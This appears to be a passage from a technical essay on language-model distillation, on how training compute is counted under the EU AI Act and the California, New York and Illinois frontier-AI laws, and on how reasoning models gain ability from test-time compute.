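G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁).

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The constants are A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315 and f₁ = 0.090. The student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap that narrows as the student gets larger or trains on more text. G widens the gap when the teacher is far ahead of the student. The formula fitted the runs to within about 1%. It can't be exactly right, because it always gives a positive gap, and some students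 that were larger than a weak teacher reached a lower loss than the teacher.

The table shows the formula's results for the smallest student in these runs, which has 198 million parameters and was trained on about 4 billion tokens. Ordinary training would give it a loss of 2.79.

| Teacher's loss | Gap | Student's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 0.24 | 2.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| 1.9 | 0.63 | 2.53 |
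| 1.6 | 1.01 | 2.61 |

All four versions of the student have the same parameter count and the same estimated training compute (6ND). The study's law for ordinary training predicts a loss of 2.0 for its 7.75-billion-parameter teacher. To reach a loss of 2.54 without a teacher, the student would need around 43 billion tokens, nearly 11 times as many as it was trained on.

That saving leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher, which has to process every token the student trains on. This teacher is 39 times the student's size, so at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, its forward passes take 13 times as much compute as training the student. Together they take about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 5.1 × 10¹⁹ for ordinary training on 43 billion tokens, so distilling from this teacher saves compute only if someone else runs the teacher.

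Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best choices under several such ways of counting the teacher's compute. If the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes too, distillation needs less compute than ordinary training, as long as the student's training stays below a limit that rises with its size. Past that limit, ordinary training catches up, because training on real text can bring a model to the lowest loss its size allows, whereas distillation can do so only with a perfectly chosen teacher. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is always better. When the compute budget includes both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student and, at large budgets, overtrained.

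These results cover only loss on web text, for students trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expected the same broad pattern when students train on text the teacher wrote, but had not tested this. Their models scored close to chance on MMLU, so the study can't show how distillation transfers reasoning ability.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In the last row of the table, a teacher stronger than any in the study makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also saw it in their actual runs. As the teacher improved, the student got better at first and then worse, and the KL divergence between them kept growing.

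In a simple mathematical model of distillation, improving the teacher provably helps the student at first and then harms it. The function to be learned is a sum of many component patterns. The teacher can represent the first m patterns and the student only the first n, and each has a limited total weight to spread over the patterns it uses. While m is smaller than n, each pattern the teacher adds is one the student can learn, so both improve. Once m exceeds n, the teacher moves weight from patterns the student can represent to patterns it can't. The teacher keeps improving, but the student's error rises because it copies the teacher's reduced weights on the patterns it could have learned.

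More training, like greater size, can make a teacher too strong for its student. In a toy task with small networks, the researchers kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, and the student eventually got worse. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found the same effect in larger models, where adding parameters or training tokens to a teacher can harm the student in pretraining. It also found that weaker teachers can improve stronger students.

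A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. The French company Mistral pretrained its small Ministral 3 models using a larger model's output probabilities. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, though the students did benefit from the stronger Medium 3.1 in post-training. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of that Korean and English family put a model about half the teacher's size between the teacher and the smallest student.

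The capacity gap seems to matter less when students learn from reasoning traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Each teacher contributed every example it had solved, so stronger teachers supplied more and harder examples. When they compared a teacher of 14 billion parameters with one of 72 billion, distillation worked on 11 of the tasks, and eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared teachers with short and long reasoning, distillation worked on ten tasks, and only two of those showed signs of a gap. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's students. The design doesn't separate the effect of the traces' quality from the effect of their number, but a developer choosing a teacher would also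 get both effects together.

There may be no general rule for which teacher works best. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that on one hard mathematics question, the most useful teacher had been given a wrong solution alongside a right one, although wrong solutions did harm on easier tests. That part of the work covered only four mathematics questions.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known demonstration of distillation from reasoning traces came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and six much smaller student models. R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but the experiment is still a clear one, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents it in detail.

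DeepSeek collected 804,745 training examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and translation, and came from the process used for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion.

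The students were existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series. DeepSeek trained each student on the examples two or three times with the ordinary next-token loss, without reinforcement learning. In the table, AIME is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier contest problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over several tries.

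| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
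| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which was then one of the leading models. Among the four Qwen students, larger models scored higher on every test. This pattern did not hold across the two families, since the Llama student with 70 billion parameters did about as well on AIME as the Qwen student with 14 billion. AIME 2024 had only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the three largest students are within one problem of each other.

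The row for reinforcement learning shows the results of training without a teacher model. DeepSeek took the same 32-billion-parameter base model and trained it by trial and error on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen, but scored well below the distilled student on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

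DeepSeek concluded that teaching a small model to reason takes less compute through distillation than through reinforcement learning, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison supports the first point for a developer who already has a teacher model. It doesn't show that distillation is more efficient overall, because the student copied solutions that R1 had learned to produce through its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. Whether to count that earlier compute toward the student's total is a matter of convention. The two methods can also be used in sequence, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the students substantially.

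Small models seem to have particular trouble finding long solutions unaided. In early trials, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B did better, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024. The distilled student of the same size scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

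Distillation can also combine abilities that separate training runs produced, whether or not the student is smaller than its teachers. DeepSeek uses it this way for its 2026 model, V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first makes separate experts in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the student had more than ten teachers and matched their probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Other developers use the same approach, usually sending each question to the teacher for its field, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes.

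### Imitation, narrow skills and transfer

A common objection is that student models learn a teacher's style, or how to solve the kind of problem in their training data, without the broader ability behind it. If so, their benchmark scores overstate how close they are to large models.

AIME gives credit only for the correct final number, so style alone can't explain the results there. A more serious worry is that the students' abilities may be narrow, since mathematics and programming made up three quarters of DeepSeek's examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 points each on graduate-level science and programming, even though its training included plenty of programming. The students with 14 billion parameters or more beat GPT-4o on every test in the table. This suggests that a very small student can learn only part of what the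 teacher can do.

DeepSeek's table also leaves out each student's scores before distillation, which Kajitsuka and colleagues consider an essential comparison. DeepSeek does state that the students beat the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Kajitsuka and colleagues made the comparison for an earlier study's set-up, in which Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters learned from solutions to problems in the MATH training set. Most students scored lower on five mathematics benchmarks after distillation than before, whether the teacher was small or large. The researchers' likely explanation is that the students could already reason well and that fine-tuning overwrote some of what they knew.

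The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Kajitsuka and colleagues started from models that had already been through post-training, while five of DeepSeek's six students started from base models. DeepSeek also had a far stronger teacher and hundreds of thousands of examples. Distillation helps most when the teacher can do something the student can't yet do, and it can make the student worse when there is little to add. The BIG-Bench Hard experiment fits this explanation, since Kajitsuka and colleagues picked tasks on which the teachers did much better than the students, and most of the students improved.

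There is some evidence that students learn more than their examples contain. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data they used to teach a small network to read digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. This is strong evidence against mere copying, but the result depends on the teacher's full probabilities, which a student trained on text alone doesn't receive.

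Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that tokens they gave a 70% chance came up about 70% of the time. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident, and more training made this worse.

For language models, the evidence on transfer to other fields is thinner. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student scored 7 points higher on graduate-level science than the version trained by reinforcement learning, although only about 1% of the student's training examples came from science and engineering. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 student on mathematics and tested a variant that gives extra weight to tokens to which the student had assigned low probability. The variant improved several mathematics scores over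 standard on-policy distillation and caused no clear decline on tests from other fields, but this isn't evidence that skill in mathematics carried over to them.

Gains can be modest when the teacher is much larger than the student. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes a student with 0.6 billion parameters that learned from a reasoning model with 30 billion. With a limit of 38,000 tokens per answer, the student's score rose from 11.35% to 15.78% on AIME 2024 and from 18.85% to 24.17% on AIME 2025. Its answers to the 2024 problems also grew from about 16,700 tokens to 29,100. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, its 2024 score rose by less than one point, so much of the student's gain depended on having room to write longer answers.

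## What should count as training compute

A distilled student model does well partly because of the computation that went into its teacher, which the 6ND rule leaves out of the student's total. There is no agreed way to include it, and the possible totals for one model can differ a hundredfold. The choice of method has legal consequences because the European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which developers must meet extra safety requirements.

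### What a total can include

Training compute should include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since all of them change the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to undercount. The model first generates many attempts at a problem, which takes about 2N FLOP per token for N active parameters, and then trains on them, which takes about 6N. A total that leaves out generating the attempts misses about a quarter of the compute, and more if the developer discards some of them before training.

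Other computation affects what the model learns without directly updating its parameters. Developers use models to generate synthetic training text, and they train separate reward models to score attempts during reinforcement learning. If a model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, the teacher must be trained first. Researchers also use compute to test training recipes on small models before a large run, and on runs that fail.

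Experiments may account for the largest share of compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including final training runs, was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. If these uncertain figures are right, GPT-4.5's final training run took less than a tenth of one year's compute budget. The rest is hard to divide among models because a lesson from a failed experiment can improve every later model, including those of competitors who learn of it.

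### One student, one teacher and several totals

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes 10²³ FLOP. The teacher model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on about 42 trillion tokens, which took 10²⁵ FLOP. For each student, the teacher generates 500 billion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 100 billion as part of the student's training data. Generating all 500 billion tokens takes 2 × 40 billion × 500 billion, or 4 × 10²² FLOP. The 100 billion tokens the developer keeps account for 0.8 × 10²² FLOP of that.

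The table shows the total for each student under five rules, depending on how many students share the teacher.

| What counts | 1 student | 10 students | 100 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student's own run | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Own run and writing the text kept | 1.08 × 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²³ |
| Own run and writing all the text | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
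| The same, plus an equal share of the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |

Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students gives totals that add up to the compute actually used, which is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 100 students. Counting the whole teacher toward every student would give about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 42 times too much. But an equal share is a poor guide to a student's ability, because training a second student cuts the first one's total from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the first student hasn't changed.

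For judging ability, it makes more sense to count all of the teacher's training compute, since a student learns just as much from a teacher that has other students. This still overstates what the student gained, because a small student learns only part of what the teacher can do. The teacher may also have learned from an earlier teacher, and it isn't clear how far back to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data, and leaves the question open.

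Adding only the compute used to generate the training text often makes little difference to the total. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would have used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of training examples, not counting rejected solutions. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them two or three times took around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Even without a teacher, a model's total training compute can be a poor guide to its ability. Each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5 had used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. The next month, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 had probably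 taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included.

According to Epoch AI, most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train reasoning models that made additional post-training much more productive, so tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Tripling post-training also took far less additional compute, because it was such a small part of the total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

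Epoch AI illustrates the saving by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold reduction in pretraining spending is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

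OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reasoning training needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

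A chip shortage also limited pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws heavily on Epoch AI's work, another hundredfold increase in compute would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have occupied about half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5's small training run is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would have been useless.

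There is also direct evidence that more pretraining still improved models. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, fitted a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months in 2024, so they probably differed little in training efficiency. The post then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend.

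That comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.5 came from a different company and a later year, and better post-training could have raised its scores. The post reports a similar result after adjusting for progress, assuming that training became four times as efficient each year, but nobody outside OpenAI could test the base models directly.

If both accounts are right, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its pretraining, and GPT-5 overtook it because OpenAI found a better use for compute. Adding up FLOP from pretraining and reinforcement learning treats them as interchangeable, but in 2025 a FLOP of reasoning training improved a model far more than a FLOP of pretraining. That difference may not last. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months, and expected it to become a large part of the budget within about a year, after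 which further growth would be expensive. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 also had an advantage that no training total includes, since it could spend longer on difficult questions.

### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

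The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer calculating cumulative training compute should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps only ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The developer need not count compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, train reward models, or run experiments that produce only knowledge. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

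Under these rules, the student in the example has a total of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4% of the threshold. Counting its teacher's training would raise the total to just over the threshold.

The guidelines treat inherited parameters differently from inherited knowledge. If a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute used to train those parameters counts. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which started from Qwen and Llama models, that principle would include the starting model's pretraining but not R1's, even though R1 supplied most of what made the distilled models unusual. Under a separate rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

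The position is less clear when a company distils its own model. The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concluded that a distilled variant's training compute includes the original's. But the annex to the guidelines excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even when the teacher and the student count as the same model. The annex is the more specific text, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

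A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps the Commission decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, developers count only compute that directly changes the parameters. The Commission's examples show that a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceeds it, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

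### How the American states count

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a model above the threshold, these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

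An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act went further. It defined a "frontier model" as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one that a developer had distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That definition covered student models trained on a teacher model's text. It fit on-policy distillation less clearly, because the student trains on text it generates itself, and it excluded students as large as their teachers.

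Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old definitions and doesn't mention distillation, so descriptions of the Act that include distilled models are out of date. The amended Act uses California's threshold and almost the same list of what counts toward it.

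The old clause would not have covered the student in the example anyway. On chips that cost $3 an hour and run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the student's 10²³ FLOP would cost about $170,000. The clause's $5 million threshold corresponds to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher's 10²⁵ FLOP was also too small for the clause to apply.

Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. It closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the evaluation group METR (2026), California's law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays audits of developers until 2028.

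The next table compares the counting rules. "Not mentioned" means that the definition of training compute neither includes nor excludes the item, so a court or regulator might have to decide whether it counts.

| Computation | EU guidelines | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
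| Writing public synthetic data | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned |

### Distilling a competitor's model

A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission, by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. The company then has no record of how the competitor's model was trained, and may not even know how many parameters it has.

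The missing training record doesn't matter for the EU's count, because the teacher's training is exempt, but the developer still has to estimate the compute used to write any private training data. In the example, if the guess at the teacher's size were off by up to a factor of two, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a reported total of 1.4 × 10²³ would pass. The greater difficulty is that a developer that broke a competitor's terms of use has a reason to leave out this compute, since reporting it would mean admitting the breach.

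Counting dollars instead of compute doesn't solve the problem. At GPT-4o's 2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, a dataset as large as DeepSeek's would have cost $43,000, and the 500 billion tokens in the example would have cost $5 million. The buyer pays to use the teacher model, but its owner may have spent far more to train it.

Who owns the teacher model may also affect the legal result. If a company distils its own large model, a regulator could treat the student as another version of a model that already has systemic risk. A competitor's student would be a separate model with a small compute total, even if the two students could do the same things. The original RAISE clause applied regardless of who owned the teacher.

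### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model exists, while a threshold based on test scores requires a model to test. A developer has to reserve chips months before a large run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the model will use. The European Commission expects developers to estimate this compute before pretraining starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold.

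Compute is also fairly easy to check. One method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Another counts the operations from the model's design and training data, as 6ND does. tmychow applied both to leaked figures for GPT-4. The hardware method gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 25,000 chips ran for 90 days at 33% of peak speed. The design method gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The two estimates use separate sets of leaks and differ by about 10%, well inside the Commission's margin.

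It is harder for a developer to hide months of work by thousands of chips than to train a model to do badly on a test. But the counting rules still leave some ways to lower the total. For instance, a developer could publish its synthetic data before training on it, which would remove the compute used to generate that data from the EU total. Distillation can reduce the counted compute by much more.

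The main argument against a threshold is that it can exclude very capable models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these models used less than 7.5 × 10²⁵, and California's threshold would have excluded them had it applied then. It would have included GPT-4.5, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the ninefold saving in Epoch AI's illustration held exactly for GPT-5, that model would have used about 2.7 × 10²⁵ and also fallen below the threshold, despite being better than GPT-4.5.

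A fixed threshold can also include too many models as the frontier advances. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released it in 2023. Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models, although GLM-5.2, another open model, scored ten points higher on the Intelligence Index. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. METR's July 2026 summary still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

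How much these errors matter depends on what regulators do after the first count. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and uses it mainly to decide who bears the burden of proof. That seems reasonable for a number that is available early but often wrong, provided the Commission looks for capable models below the threshold. Its AI Office has only recently begun to use its powers, and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

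The American laws rely much more heavily on the compute threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 during its passage to exclude models below the threshold and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the bill's terms by regulation. A company that only distils other companies' models, and never trains one above 10²⁶ operations, has no duties under the California law, no matter how capable its models become.

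## How one model gains ability by working longer on an answer

The third assumption behind judging a model by its size is that every model does about the same small amount of work per answer. GPT-5 breaks this assumption because it can spend longer on difficult questions. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and the user can often choose roughly how long it works. Changing how long a model works changes its score, sometimes by more than the difference between that model and its successor, even though its parameters and training compute stay the same.

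### What an answer costs

A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, so an answer of T tokens takes about 2NT FLOP. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens uses 2 × 70 billion × 500, or 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens uses 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, four times as much, even though it is a tenth the size.

The work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, a small item in training, matters more as answers get longer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the cost of a token as roughly

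2N + 2 × layers × width × context length.

For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the second term is about 37% of the first when the text is 20,000 tokens long. This raises the ratio in the example from four towards five.

A count of output tokens leaves out the computation a model uses to process the text it reads. An agent, for example, repeatedly rereads a growing record of what it has done. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million during the company's Intelligence Index tests, or about 31 tokens read for each one written. The provider can store and reuse its calculations for text the model has already processed, so reading takes much less computation than that ratio suggests.

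### Longer chains, more attempts, search and teams

The simplest way to use more computation is a longer chain of thought. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps of a calculation it can complete before it has to write something. Writing out intermediate steps gets around that limit. To answer 47 × 86 directly, a model has to work out the first digit of 4,042 before writing anything. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, only an easy sum remains. A longer chain also lets the model check a result, find a mistake and try another method.

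Alternatively, the model can make many separate attempts. If each has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 39%.

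Someone still has to pick out the correct answer. A vote selects the most common answer, so it works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. That is unlikely when the right answer comes up only 5% of the time. If one wrong answer comes up 20% of the time, it will probably win the vote, and more attempts make that more likely.

A checker can find a rare correct answer, for example by running a program against tests, but it has to be very reliable. If a model is right 5% of the time, fifty attempts give an average of 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones. A checker that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones leaves about five right answers for every wrong one. If it passes 10% of the wrong ones, wrong answers outnumber right ones by almost two to one, and making more attempts doesn't change that ratio.

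The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can give badly wrong results. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved 96%. Evidently Sol could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Astra's score rose from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four, so it could solve nearly all the tasks it failed the first time.

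Guided search checks partial solutions, so the model can drop a bad one early. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. The model would have to write about 23 complete solutions, or 230 steps, for a 92% chance that at least one is correct. If a perfect checker tests each step as it appears, and the model gets up to three tries at each, it has the same 92% chance of success after writing about 12 steps.

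Game programs worked this way long before language models did. As Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo examined far fewer, because one neural network proposed promising moves and another judged the resulting positions. The best-known version for language models is tree of thought, in which a model extends several lines of reasoning and continues the better ones. However, judging an unfinished argument is usually harder than judging a Go position, and the arithmetic above depends on a checker that makes no mistakes.

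Teams of agents divide a task among several copies of a model that work at the same time. OpenAI introduced such a setting, called ultra, with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that ultra uses four subagents at an effort level similar to max, the highest single-agent setting. He expects the two settings to get similar benchmark scores. If so, the team mainly saves time. A team can also make independent attempts or check its members' work, and then the same arithmetic applies as for any other set of attempts.

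### Training a model to use a long chain of thought

Before reasoning models, people could get a chain of thought by adding "think step by step" to a question. This helped with arithmetic and logic, but the gains were limited. Models had learned from published solutions, which contained few false starts, so they often carried an early mistake through to the final answer.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give several other reasons why early attempts to use more test-time compute gained little. Models handled long texts poorly. Separately trained checkers were expensive and tended to overfit, working well on their training examples but worse on new ones. The models were also so weak that developers gained more from improving each attempt than from generating more of them.

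Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed this. The basic procedure is short:

1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem.
3. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt a reward of 0.
4. A training step makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The model then makes new attempts.

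A popular version called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Every token in a correct attempt gets a score of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

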